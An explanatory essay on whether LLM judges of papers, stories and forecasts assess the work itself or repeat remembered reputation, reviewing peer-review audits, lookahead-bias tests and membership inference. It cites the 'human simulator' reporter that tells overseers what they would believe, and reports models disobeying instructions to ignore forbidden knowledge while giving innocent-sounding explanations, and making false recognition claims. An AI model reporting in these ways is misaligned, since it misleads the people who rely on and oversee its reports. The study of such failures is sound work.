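# Telling apart a model's own judgment from its reproduction of what people say about a question

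## What separates judging a question from repeating what is said about it?

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of human writing to predict how a text continues. Besides asking for facts, people now ask these models to judge whether an argument holds, whether a short story is any good, or whether a conference should accept a paper. The training text often already contains other people's verdicts on the same argument, story or paper. A model's verdict can therefore come from the work itself or from what people have written about it, and the wording of the answer seldom shows which.

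Suppose someone asks a model to rate a famous machine learning paper out of 10. The model answers 8 and adds a paragraph about the paper's simple idea and clean experiments. An 8 is real praise, because on the review form of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, a 6 already means "marginally above the acceptance threshold", according to the prompt in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026). A careful reader could well give the paper an 8, but so could someone who had read only the title and remembered that the paper won an award and is widely cited. The model's supporting paragraph doesn't help much to tell these two cases apart, because blog posts about the paper also mention the simple idea and the clean experiments.

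This kind of memory is common enough to be a concern. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 papers that ICLR had already decided on. The model named a first author for 27 of them, all correctly. The same problem arises with fiction. *What is Good?* (2026), a study of how a model rates prose, includes the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* among its literary samples and warns that recognizing the sources may bias the model towards the familiar or the authoritative.

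### Where a model's opinions come from

Training first teaches a model to predict the next word or part of a word in a text, by adjusting the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. This procedure doesn't separate facts from opinions. The model learns to predict a sentence that calls a film overrated in the same way as one that gives the boiling point of water. If most people who write about the film call it overrated, the model has to learn that to predict their writing well.

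When developers publish a model's training text, researchers can check how closely the model's opinions match it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for three open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. They sampled documents from the training sets, classified each document's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and tested the models on 239 statements from European voting advice applications. The stances in the text and those of the models had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For OLMo 3, the only model whose later training data were also open, the correlation was already above 0.9 before that later training. The study covered only eight issues, and one of the three models gave too many invalid answers for its result to be statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues also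 stress that a correlation cannot establish that the text caused the models' stances, though one would expect a correlation if it did.

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model further on example conversations and on ratings. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. Other models can also provide the ratings instead of people. This further training adds the raters' preferences to the opinions the model picked up in pretraining, many of which remain. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models. When the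 two scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the one that started from Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one that started from Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers traced the difference to the pretrained models.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. *DatedGPT* (2026) shows the effect in a family of models, each trained only on text up to a given year. For the model that stops in 2020, text from later years becomes steadily harder to predict. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a cutoff of December 2025, according to *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026), a study of how well models can predict whether a conference will accept a paper. A paper that first appeared in the spring of 2026 therefore has no reputation in that model's training text, while a celebrated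 paper from 2017 almost certainly does.

Contamination is the presence in the training text of test items, their answers or verdicts on them. *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (Schoenegger and Park, 2023) gives the example of an organic chemistry exam question. A model that answers it correctly may understand the chemistry, or its training text may have included the question and its answer. Contamination is harder to avoid with verdicts than with exams because people publish verdicts openly. A well-known paper enters the training text along with reviews, forum threads, citations and commentary about it, and ICLR also publishes its reviews of rejected papers.

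Still, a model can have seen an item without remembering the verdict on it. Konan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 recognized many of their test papers, but the decisions it claimed to remember were no more accurate than chance once they corrected for its bias towards "accept".

This matters most for LLM judges, language models that people use to score, rank or choose between pieces of work, usually with a set of written criteria. They are faster and cheaper than human graders. Guo reports that the AI conference AAAI gave every main-track submission to its 2026 meeting a machine-written review alongside the human ones. The usual evidence for a judge's quality is its agreement with people, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early and influential figure of over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat tasks.

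### Three ways to arrive at an 8

The model in the opening example might be recalling a verdict on this particular paper. In that case, its 8 reproduces praise for the paper from its training text.

Or the model might be applying general standards that it learned from people. From thousands of reviews in its training text, it has learned roughly what reviewers look for, such as a fair baseline or conclusions that the data support, and it checks the paper against those standards. Graduate students also learn their standards from other people. The verdict is still the model's own assessment, because it depends on what is in the paper, and the same standards would apply to a paper that nobody has discussed. The assessment may be poor, since a model can misread a proof or hold a silly standard.

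Or the model might be predicting what a typical person would say. Models can do this on request. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, treat language models as implicit models of people. They gave GPT-4 an old survey question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, and had it answer as a socialist, a libertarian and so on. The answers changed with the assigned politics, and still did when the shovels were replaced with bread or sunscreen to guard against memorization. These answers are clearly not GPT-4's own view, because the prompt told it whom to imitate. But a model might also imitate people when the prompt asks for its own opinion.

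Recall and prediction both yield secondhand verdicts, since what the model reports is at bottom the opinion that people hold, or would hold, about the item. Applying learned standards does not. (Whether a secondhand verdict is worth less is a separate matter.)

Some evidence suggests that a model's own answer can differ from its prediction of other people's answers. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) had 41 models answer questionnaires once as themselves and once as a typical human. Among the quarter of models least willing to claim troubled feelings, agreement with items about distress averaged 0.19 when they answered as themselves and 0.47 when they answered as a typical human, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the quarter most willing, the averages were nearly the same, at 0.54 and 0.58. These questions are about the model itself,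 and developers train models on how to answer them, so the gap may be much smaller, or absent, when the question is about a paper.

Prediction is probably the hardest of the three to identify, because a good predictor may read the item closely. Konan and colleagues trained models only on papers, with author names removed, and the decisions that conferences made about them. Their best model correctly predicts 68% of decisions on a set of ICLR papers, half of them accepted and half rejected. It plainly uses the paper's content, and it would work on a paper that nobody has seen. But it is trained to predict the committee's decision. If committees favor fashionable topics, a perfect predictor will favor them too, whereas a model that applies a standard of soundness need not.

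Researchers who test models on forecasting ran into a similar difficulty early. Schoenegger and Park write that the line between understanding and memorization is "not trivial to rigorously formalize", because understanding also comes from the training text. They think what matters most is generalization, meaning whether the ability carries over to questions that were not in the text. The same idea underlies the requirement that a model's own assessment use standards it would also apply to items it has never seen.

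### A simple model of a verdict

It helps to write the possibilities down as a formula. Let v be the verdict, m the merit that the model reads off the item itself, and r the item's reputation, meaning the overall standing that the discourse gives it. Then

v = a·m + b·r + noise

The weight a measures how much the verdict depends on the item, and b how much it depends on the reputation. The noise is whatever varies from one run or one phrasing of the question to the next. Reputation, in turn, is usually not baseless. People read the paper too, so

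r = m + e

where e is an error that people share. This is different from ordinary disagreement between reviewers, which averages out when enough of them weigh in. The shared error survives the averaging. It can come from fashion, or from a famous laboratory's name on the first page, or from one enthusiastic thread that everybody read. Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, point to the "Matthew effect", by which well-known authors attract still more attention, as a reason why citation counts partly measure reputation.

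Their own experiment gives reason to doubt that models store much about a paper's reputation. They quizzed 17 models on the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers, and found that how well a model remembered a paper had a correlation of only 0.15 with the paper's later citations. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so stronger models may well store more.

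Putting the second formula into the first gives

v = (a + b)·m + b·e + noise

so merit reaches the verdict by both routes. Where people are right about a paper, e is zero and only the sum a + b matters. A researcher could collect ten thousand such papers and still not be able to tell a from b. The only papers that separate them are the ones people have got wrong.

An invented example with four papers shows how this affects a comparison with human ratings. Judge A only reads the papers (a = 1, b = 0), and judge B only repeats what is said about them (a = 0, b = 1). The noise is zero to keep the arithmetic simple. The human raters have read the papers but have also heard what is said about them, so their average rating falls halfway between merit and reputation.

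| | Merit | Reputation | Human rating | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Paper 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Paper 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Paper 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Both judges match the human ratings exactly on papers 1 and 4, and both miss by one point on papers 2 and 3. They rank these two papers in opposite orders, and judge B's order is wrong. But each judge correlates with the human ratings at 0.95, so anyone who validated them in the usual way would approve both and might pick the cheaper one.

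The exact tie is contrived, because it depends on the human raters falling halfway between the two judges. If the raters instead go by reputation alone, judge B agrees with them perfectly and judge A's correlation drops to 0.8, so the judge that reads the papers looks worse. Recruiting more raters of the same kind doesn't fix this, because they all share e.

Real ratings show something similar. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, took 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated, and compared both panels with the same LLM judge. The judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.55 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.04. One crowdworker's ratings predicted those of the other four at above 0.6, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. The crowdworkers seem to have responded more to the article than to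 the summary, since their ratings varied with the source article but not detectably with the system that had written the summary. Narayanan claims only that the two panels measure different things, not that the experts are right. The m in the formula also presupposes some standard of merit, and people may not agree on one.

After the first round of peer review at ICLR, authors reply, reviewers discuss, and the reviewers' scores move closer together. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) simulated those score changes without adding any new information about the papers. The reviewers agreed more, but the list of accepted papers got worse. First-round scores come before this convergence, but they are noisy. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found that one reviewer's rating had a correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two.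 Quite different judges can therefore match these ratings about equally well.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how this problem arises in training. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond and has a component, the reporter, trained to answer people's questions about what happened to the diamond. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", reports what the system has worked out. Another, the "human simulator", predicts what a person would believe after watching the camera footage and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers on every case that people label correctly, so training on those cases does not favor the translator. If people ever label a case wrongly, training favors the simulator, because it copies the mistake. In the formula's terms, human ratings that contain e reward a judge for reproducing e. Training a judge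 on such ratings could therefore raise both b and the judge's agreement with people, and a developer would read the higher agreement as progress.

### How a test can pull merit and reputation apart

Merit and reputation usually go together, so a test has to change one while holding the other fixed. Suppose paper 2 has a merit of 4 and a reputation of 6. A recall probe names the paper without showing its text, so judge A can only guess, while judge B still answers 6. A label swap keeps the text but changes the stated author or standing, which should leave judge A at 4. An altered item changes the text instead. If someone breaks the central proof so that the merit falls to 1, judge A's score falls too, while judge B stays at 6 as long as it recognizes the paper. (Counterfactual tasks apply the same idea to problems with known answers.) A fresh item, which nobody had discussed when the model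 was trained, gives judge B no reputation to repeat, although a model that predicts opinions can still guess what people will say. Researchers can also train copies of a model on texts that differ only in what they contain about paper 2, so that any disagreement between the copies about the paper comes from the discourse.

None of these is as clean in practice as in the example. The weight b combines how strongly a model has memorized a particular outcome with how readily it applies that memory when answering. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) separates the two for models that make predictions about companies from news headlines. A recall probe can detect memorization but cannot establish that the model applies what it memorized, because a model might know that people give paper 2 a 6 and still answer 4 after reading it.

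For this reason some forecasting researchers run several tests together. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses four. It checks whether the model remembers when the economic data came out, compares two models with different cutoffs, and checks whether the model has memorized how economic variables relate to later currency returns. It also builds an investment portfolio using only what the model remembers of past returns. That portfolio shows how much an investor could earn from recall alone, and anything the model's forecasts earn beyond that needs another explanation.

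## What can a model say about something it has not been shown?

When a model rates a story from the title alone in a recall probe, it may be remembering reviews, remembering the story itself from its training text, or just guessing from the title. A good probe needs a way to distinguish memory from guessing.

Researchers have developed such probes most fully for stock forecasts, where the market later supplies a correct answer.

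### Asking about Kodak without the news

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. The next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Suppose a researcher tests how well a language model interprets financial news by showing it a headline about the loan and asking whether the news is good or bad for the share price. The model answers "good" with full confidence. That is correct, and a sensible reader with no memory of 2020 would probably have answered the same. But the model's training text almost certainly contained months of coverage of the surge.

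In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, the finance researchers Gao, Jiang and Yan asked the same model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, a second question without showing it the news. The prompt gave only the company's name, its ticker symbol and a date. They asked whether Kodak's closing price on July 29, 2020 was up or down from the previous trading day, and told the model to answer "up", "down" or "unknown" using only what it recalled about Kodak on that date.

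The researchers look at more than the word that comes out. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next one, and they read off the probabilities of the three permitted answers. Their measure, which they call Lookahead Propensity, is

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

It is close to 1 when the model commits to a direction and close to 0 when the model puts nearly all the probability on "unknown". For Kodak, P(up) alone was about 0.9999.

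LAP measures commitment, so a model that confidently misremembers also scores 1. To check whether the memories are accurate, the researchers compared P(up) − P(down) with next-day share returns for 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. When the difference was one unit higher, the return was 0.26 percentage points higher on average. Nearly all of this association came from the half of the sample with higher LAP. The comparison adjusts for each company's average return and each day's average return, so a general expectation that good companies rise doesn't explain the result.

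The best evidence that LAP measures memory is that it falls to almost zero after the model's training cutoff in December 2023. LAP averaged 0.41 over the years before the cutoff and peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic kept the stock market in the news. It stayed below 0.0001 on all 7,806 questions about dates in 2024.

### From having a memory to using it

To test whether the model drew on its memory when it read the headline, the researchers start from a simple description of a forecast. Let s be the part of the next day's return that the news makes predictable, and u the surprise that nobody could have known. Then

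outcome = s + u

forecast = s + γ·L·u

Here L is how strongly the model has memorized this outcome (LAP is a proxy for it), and γ is how readily the model uses such memories when it forecasts. A forecast that uses no memory of the outcome contains no u. If some of u has leaked in, the forecast and the outcome share that part of u as well as s, so they are more closely correlated. The leak grows with L, so the forecast should look most accurate where the memory is strongest.

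The size of this effect follows from the two formulas. When the forecast is one point higher, the outcome is on average higher by

slope = (Var(s) + γ·L·Var(u)) / (Var(s) + γ²·L²·Var(u))

where Var is the variance. Take an invented case in which Var(s) is 1 and Var(u) is 100, since daily returns are mostly surprise, and γ is 0.1. With no memory (L = 0) the slope is 1. It rises to 4.8 at L = 0.5 and to 5.5 at L = 1.

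In real data nobody observes s and u separately, so the researchers estimate a regression:

outcome = β₁·forecast + β₂·LAP + β₃·(forecast × LAP) + error

The coefficient on the product, β₃, measures how much more the outcome changes with each step in the forecast when LAP is 1 than when it is 0. If the model never applies its memories, β₃ should be zero. A positive β₃ suggests that the model is using memory, because reading headlines better would not obviously improve its forecasts specifically on the days it can recall without a headline.

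The estimate was positive. Leaving LAP aside, each step up in the headline signal, from bad to neutral or from neutral to good, was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. With the product included, the increase per step was 0.14% when LAP was 0 and 0.30% when LAP was 1. A one-standard-deviation rise in LAP added 0.067 percentage points, about 32% of the overall effect. The researchers repeated the test using earnings-call transcripts to have the model predict a company's investment spending two quarters later. The amplification was about 12% and only just statistically significant. Recall was also much lower in this test, with an average LAP of 0.03.

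For 2024, β₃ was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers treat this as confirmation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because LAP stayed near zero that year and the product could therefore reveal little. A rival explanation is that LAP tends to be high when coverage is heavy, and headlines about heavily covered companies might move prices more for ordinary reasons. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* argues that such an effect would partly persist after the cutoff, but LAP varied too little in 2024 to show whether it did. One could carry each company's earlier average LAP forward into 2024 and see whether headlines about companies with high averages still predict returns unusually well.

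The headline signal still worked in 2024, when a step was worth 0.44%, about twice the earlier figure. So the model gets some information from the headline, and memory explains only part of its earlier success.

The test can also miss memory. It assumes that the slope keeps rising with LAP, and in the invented case this fails if γ is 0.5. The slope then reaches 4.8 at L = 0.1 but falls to about 2 at L = 1, because by then the forecast consists mostly of u. If the model recites the outcome perfectly, forecast and outcome are identical and the slope is 1, as it is for a model with no memory. The paper states this assumption and suggests estimating the slope separately for low, middle and high LAP.

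### What changes when there is no share price

Much of this procedure also applies to verdicts on papers or stories. The prompt would name the work and ask whether it is good or bad, with "unknown" as a third answer. If a provider hides the probabilities, a researcher can ask the question many times and count the answers, as the paper recommends.

Choosing the outcome is difficult. A conference's decision on a paper could stand in for the next-day return, but that decision is a human verdict and contains the shared error e from the formula in the previous section. A positive β₃ would then mean that the model agrees with the committee more on papers whose reception it remembers. Recall would produce that pattern, but so would reviewers judging famous papers more consistently than obscure ones, because even a judge with no memory would then agree with them more on the famous papers. A later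 fact that doesn't depend on opinion, such as a failed replication or an error in a proof, would be a better outcome, but such facts exist for only a small share of papers, and there is nothing comparable for stories.

Even without an outcome, one could compare three verdicts on the same item: the model's verdict after reading the text, its answer to the recall probe, and the verdict of a second model whose training cutoff falls before the item appeared. If the first model's verdict after reading differs from the second model's in the direction of the recall answer, and differs more on items where the recall answer is confident, memory is the likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because a model with an earlier cutoff is usually also a weaker judge.

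A second difficulty is that a title can help a model guess. The word "Kodak" and a date are little help to someone who doesn't remember July 29, 2020, but an editor can make a decent guess at the quality of an unfamiliar Chekhov story from the author's name. The title-only probes that researchers have run on conference papers have the same problem. Such a probe therefore needs a baseline, such as invented titles or titles too recent for the model to know, to show how well a model can do by guessing. It also needs the "unknown" option, because otherwise a model that doesn't remember the work has to guess a number, and the guess looks like a memory.

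### A hundred stories, with and without the text

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, compared the two kinds of verdict on fiction. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini score 100 short stories: 50 canonical ones by writers such as Chekhov, Kafka and Woolf, 30 from pulp magazines, and 20 written by language models. In one mode, they gave the model the text without title or author and instructed it to use no prior knowledge of literary works. In the other, they gave it only the title and author and asked for the consensus of critics and scholars. In both modes, the model scored each story from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities, such as the treatment of power, emotional complexity and moral reflection.

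The overall mean was 3.74 from the text and 3.72 from the title. The 12 qualities fall into three groups, and the two modes differed by at most 0.05 in each group.

Wang and Zhou describe this as robustness. Their more optimistic interpretation is that the scores capture real literary properties, which a judge can identify either by analyzing the text or by drawing on existing criticism. They also offer a more cautious one, that a famous story's style activates what the model has learned about the story, even without the title. They think both are probably partly true, and conclude that the method works "with equal confidence" on stories critics haven't yet discussed.

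The cautious reading deserves more weight than they give it. The canonical stories date from 1835 to 1990 and appear in anthologies and university courses, so the training text probably contains many of them in full, along with essays about them. A model may still recognize a Kafka story after his name is removed, and a title can prompt it to recall the story as well as the criticism. If both prompts make the model recall the same material, the scores will agree whether or not it can judge fiction well.

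Equal means are also weak evidence of agreement. Suppose a model scores four stories 5, 4, 3 and 2 from their texts and 2, 3, 4 and 5 from their titles. Both modes average 3.5, but they rank the stories in opposite orders. In the earlier formula, the title mode returns the reputation r = m + e, so its mean over 100 stories is the average merit plus the average error. If critics overrate some stories and underrate others by about as much, the errors cancel in the mean, however large they are for single stories. Wang and Zhou tested only whether the means differ and don't report how well the two modes agree story by story.

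Even a high correlation between the two modes across all 100 stories would be weak evidence. With both modes combined, the canonical stories averaged 4.02, the pulp stories 3.85 and the machine-written ones 2.83. A judge that only recognized which group a story belonged to, and gave every story its group's average, would produce a fairly high correlation. Comparing how the two modes rank the 50 canonical stories would be more informative.

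The machine-written stories came from a public dataset, and presumably no critic has written about any of them, so a request for the critical consensus on them has no correct answer. Wang and Zhou don't explain how they dealt with this. The prompt let the model state low confidence but didn't let it decline to score, and all 600 evaluations produced scores.

The average of 2.83 for these stories could have arisen in at least two ways. If the title mode gave them noncommittal scores of around 3.7, the text mode must have averaged below 2. The two modes then disagreed widely on a fifth of the stories, and smaller gaps in the other direction on the human-written stories hid this in the overall mean. If the title mode also gave them about 2.8, GPT-5-mini scored them low without a text or a reception to go on. It might have guessed from the titles, or inferred from the author's name that a machine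 wrote the story. Separate averages for each group in each mode would show which of these happened and give the study the baseline it lacks.

In the study, a second evaluation of each story by GPT-5-mini came within half a point of the first more than 94% of the time. This consistency doesn't show that the model reached its verdicts by reading the stories, because a model can repeat a remembered verdict just as consistently.

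### Recognizing a text without its title

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can show whether they recognize an untitled text. In Birger Moëll's study *What is Good?*, one such model, DeepSeek R1, rated 30 short passages in six tiers, from Nobel-level literature down to anonymous forum posts. Its reasoning named the author or the work for 6 of the passages, all in the top two tiers. On George Orwell's essay "Shooting an Elephant", it wrote, "I recognize this as Orwell's work immediately".

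The model put 4 of the 6 recognized passages in the correct tier (66.7%), against 20 of the other 24 (83.3%). These numbers can't support the study's suggestion that the model judges more accurately when it doesn't know what it is reading, because one more correct answer among the 6 would have made the two rates identical. The study is also inconsistent about which passages the model recognized. It counts an essay by Joan Didion among the errors on recognized passages, yet its list of the six includes Gay Talese's profile of Frank Sinatra but not the Didion essay. Going by that list, the rates are 5 of 6 (83%) and 19 of 24 (79%), so the model did slightly better on the passages it recognized. The two errors counted on recognized passages are also debatable, since each time the model moved a celebrated piece of journalism up into the literary tier.

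Recognition might also raise the scores. The four literary passages that the model recognized averaged 9.5 out of 10, and the one it didn't, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got an 8. To investigate, Moëll wrote five pastiches, new passages in the style of the same five authors about people and places that don't occur in their books. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the pastiches 7.8. A bonus for famous authors would produce such a gap, but so would the lower quality of the pastiches, as Moëll acknowledges. The Toni Morrison pastiche averaged 9.0 and the Kazuo Ishiguro one 5.8, so something in the text affected the scores. Little-known work by accomplished writers would make a fairer comparison, and Moëll recommends it for future research.

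A further experiment simplified famous passages in various ways. Replacing unusual words with common ones lowered scores by 0.4 points on average, and stripping out vocabulary, rhythm, imagery, voice and sentence structure together lowered them by 5.6. The study takes the large drop as evidence that the model isn't simply giving high scores to works it knows. That is reasonable, but the most heavily altered versions may no longer be recognizable. The opening of *Beloved* becomes "The house was bad. It had bad feelings." The version with simpler words still begins with the number 124 and keeps Morrison's sentences nearly intact, so a model could easily recognize it, and versions of that kind kept almost their whole score. Asking the model to name the source of each altered version would help show whether scores fell because the writing was worse or because the model no longer recognized it.

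### Moral arguments without their source

Models don't need the source text for some tasks. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and broke each argument into premises and a conclusion. In one version of the task, a model received the premises and the passage they came from, and had to supply the conclusion. An LLM judge compared its answers with the reference conclusion and computed an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses the right conclusion or adds wrong ones.

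Kierans and colleagues then removed the passage. Google's gemini-3.1-pro did better without it in every variant of the prompt, by 0.13 to 0.27. OpenAI's gpt-5.1 rose from 0.544 to 0.679 in the variant that names the moral theory. The effects on Anthropic's Claude models were small and mixed. They conclude that the models learned these arguments in training and can reconstruct them without the passage.

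That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the premises stayed in the prompt. One of their sample questions uses the thought experiment of a machine that guarantees a lifetime of pleasure. The premises are that refusing the machine would be irrational if pleasure and pain were all that mattered, and that refusing it is not irrational. Anyone who can follow an argument can conclude that pleasure and pain are not all that matters, even if they have never heard of the machine. A model that reasons well would therefore reach the same conclusion without the passage. As Kierans and colleagues point out, the passage may even get in the way, because it contains further claims that a model might list as conclusions, and extra conclusions lower the score.

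A recall probe for this task would withhold the premises too and give only the argument's name. One could also change a premise so that a different conclusion follows, and see whether the model still gives the famous one. The benchmark is also small, and its grading is rough because the LLM judge agreed only moderately with the human who checked it. The task is to reconstruct an argument, so a model could do it perfectly from memory and still assess for itself whether the argument is sound.

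### Trying to keep the memory out

A model that may be drawing on memory can be told not to, as Wang and Zhou did in their text mode. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether models follow such an instruction when they forecast the US economy. One prompt tells the model not to use any knowledge of the world after May 15, 2002, apart from the statistics in the prompt. It gives the date as May 15, 2005, states the interest rate, economic growth and inflation at that time, and asks for the interest rate a year later. A second prompt has the same numbers and the same prohibition but gives the date as February 15, 2030. A model that used nothing after 2002 except those numbers should make the same forecast in both cases.

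They ran such pairs of prompts for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 forecasts for each prompt, on three open-weight models: Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three failed the test for interest rates, inflation and growth. The paired forecasts differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic. Given the statistics of November 2008, the models mostly described the start of a recession when the prompt gave the real date, and expressed more concern about inflation when it gave 2030. DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations for the real date often sounded entirely reasonable and mentioned no forbidden events, so only the comparison with the fake date gave grounds for suspicion.

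A failed test doesn't prove that a model used the outcome it was supposed to predict. In the example, it might have used its knowledge of 2003 and 2004, which the prompt also forbids but which a forecaster in 2005 would have had. Models may also respond to the date itself. For instance, some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, though comparing the same months didn't remove the difference. A pass doesn't prove that the model obeyed either, since forbidden knowledge could affect both forecasts equally. Eliseev and Seleznev make this point too, and treat a failure as a reason to distrust a model's apparent accuracy on past data. When a model is asked for a verdict, telling it to judge only the text likewise doesn't guarantee that it will.

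Masking removes the names and dates that might trigger a memory, but a model can sometimes recall the material without them. In the literary passages, DeepSeek R1 identified Morrison from the prose alone. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* reports a similar problem in economics, where Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that neither masking nor instructions kept models from recalling past values. Masking can also remove information needed for a fair judgment. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which anonymizing earnings call transcripts often did more harm, through lost information, than the bias it was meant to remove. Taking the names and dates out of a historical novel would likewise change the book being judged.

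Membership inference tries to determine from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. The usual assumption is that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on. Roy and colleagues applied five such methods to seven open-weight models and 42,800 prompts, most of them about a particular company on a particular date. For each date, they tested whether the scores could identify the models whose training text included that date. After they adjusted for the fact that some models produce higher scores than others on any text, the accuracies were between 0.49 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Before the adjustment, they were between 0.64 and 0.99.

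They had also built a combined score that separated dates before and after the cutoff perfectly, but only because it included the distance to the cutoff. LAP avoids this circularity because its calculation doesn't use the cutoff. In the first version of their paper, they reported that filtering out suspect forecasts improved investment returns. They withdraw that claim in the second version, where no filter beat the unfiltered forecasts after trading costs, and dropping the weakest model worked better than any filter.

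The largest of the seven models had 7 billion parameters, and larger models tend to memorize more, so membership inference might work better on them. Even a perfect method would not settle the main question about verdicts, because a model may have been trained on a story but none of its reviews, or on reviews but not the story. The most reliable way to rule out both kinds of exposure is to use a model trained only on text from before the story appeared, but training one the size of today's leading models is very expensive.

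## Do models judge research papers or remember how they were received?

Peer review offers some of the best evidence on this question, mainly because ICLR makes so much of its process public. If a model is trained after the decisions, its training data may include everything written about how a paper was received. In the weeks before each year's decisions, nobody knows which of the thousands of new submissions will be accepted.

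In November 2026, Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review submissions to ICLR 2027, which announces its decisions on December 16. The models had no web access and saw each paper's main text without author names or references. They filled in the official review form, which asks for a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counts a 3 or 4 as accepting the paper. Some of the models also reviewed 40 papers that ICLR had decided on the year before and 24 papers that had won awards at conferences in 2025 and 2026.

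### What models remember about papers

Guo's recall probe used the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 submissions: 15 selected for talks, 15 other accepted papers, 15 rejected and 15 withdrawn. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized 28 of the papers and named the correct first author for 27. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized 24 and named the correct first author for each. Neither model reported recognizing any of 20 invented titles, so they almost certainly do remember the real papers they recognized. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognized none of the 60, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon recognized one. These three models may remember less about the papers, or they may just be less likely to report what they remember.

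Opus 5.5 was more likely to recognize papers that had been better received. It knew 10 of the 15 papers accepted as talks, 8 of the other accepted papers, 6 of the rejected ones and 4 of the withdrawn ones. Familiarity alone therefore partly predicts a paper's reception. Someone who guessed "accepted" for the 28 familiar titles and "not accepted" for the rest would be right about 38 of the 60 papers, or 63%, without remembering any of the decisions. That isn't far below the 68% that Konan and colleagues' best model reached by reading a different set of ICLR papers.

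Shen and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.15 between models' scores on a memory quiz about papers and the papers' later citations. They suggest that such patterns arise because widely discussed papers recur in the training text, so models remember them better. The correlation was 0.19 for papers from 2024 and only 0.06 for papers from 2023. The 2024 papers had hardly any citations when developers trained the models, so the models can't simply have memorized the citation counts. Scores on questions about a paper's authors correlated most strongly with citations, which suggests that some of this memory is about well-known people rather than the papers themselves.

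The differences were small, though. Llama-3.2-3B, the model whose memory tracked citations most closely, correctly answered 32% of the questions about uncited papers and 42% of those about papers with 500 or more citations. Each question had four or five options, so random guessing would get 20–25% right.

### Does recognizing a paper raise its score?

At the end of each review in Guo's audit, the model also stated whether it recognized the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to recognize 11 of 39 papers from ICLR 2026 and accepted all 11, including three that the conference had rejected and one that had been withdrawn. Guo estimated how many it would have accepted anyway from its acceptance rates for other papers with the same outcome at ICLR. It had accepted 3 of the 4 other papers chosen for talks, and 1 of the 5 others that ICLR rejected despite fairly good reviews. At these rates, it would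 have accepted about 5 of the 11. Guo puts the probability of it accepting all 11 at 0.0006, after allowing for the small number of papers behind each rate.

Two other results make it doubtful that memory raised the scores, although this result suggests it did. Opus 4.6 recognized none of these papers when it saw only their titles. It also claimed to recognize 19 of the 284 ICLR 2027 submissions it reviewed, but it cannot have read them, because all 19 first appeared online three to nine months after Anthropic released the model. It accepted 15 of those 19, compared with about 12 expected from its usual acceptance rates.

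A more likely explanation is that the model claimed to recognize the paper because it had rated it favorably. The prompt asked for the rating first and the recognition claim last, so the model had already written a 3 or a 4 when it answered whether it knew the paper. A strong paper may also resemble the well-known papers in the training text. Either way, a model's statement that it recognizes something is poor evidence that it does, and a researcher who relied on such statements would have concluded that memory had a large effect here.

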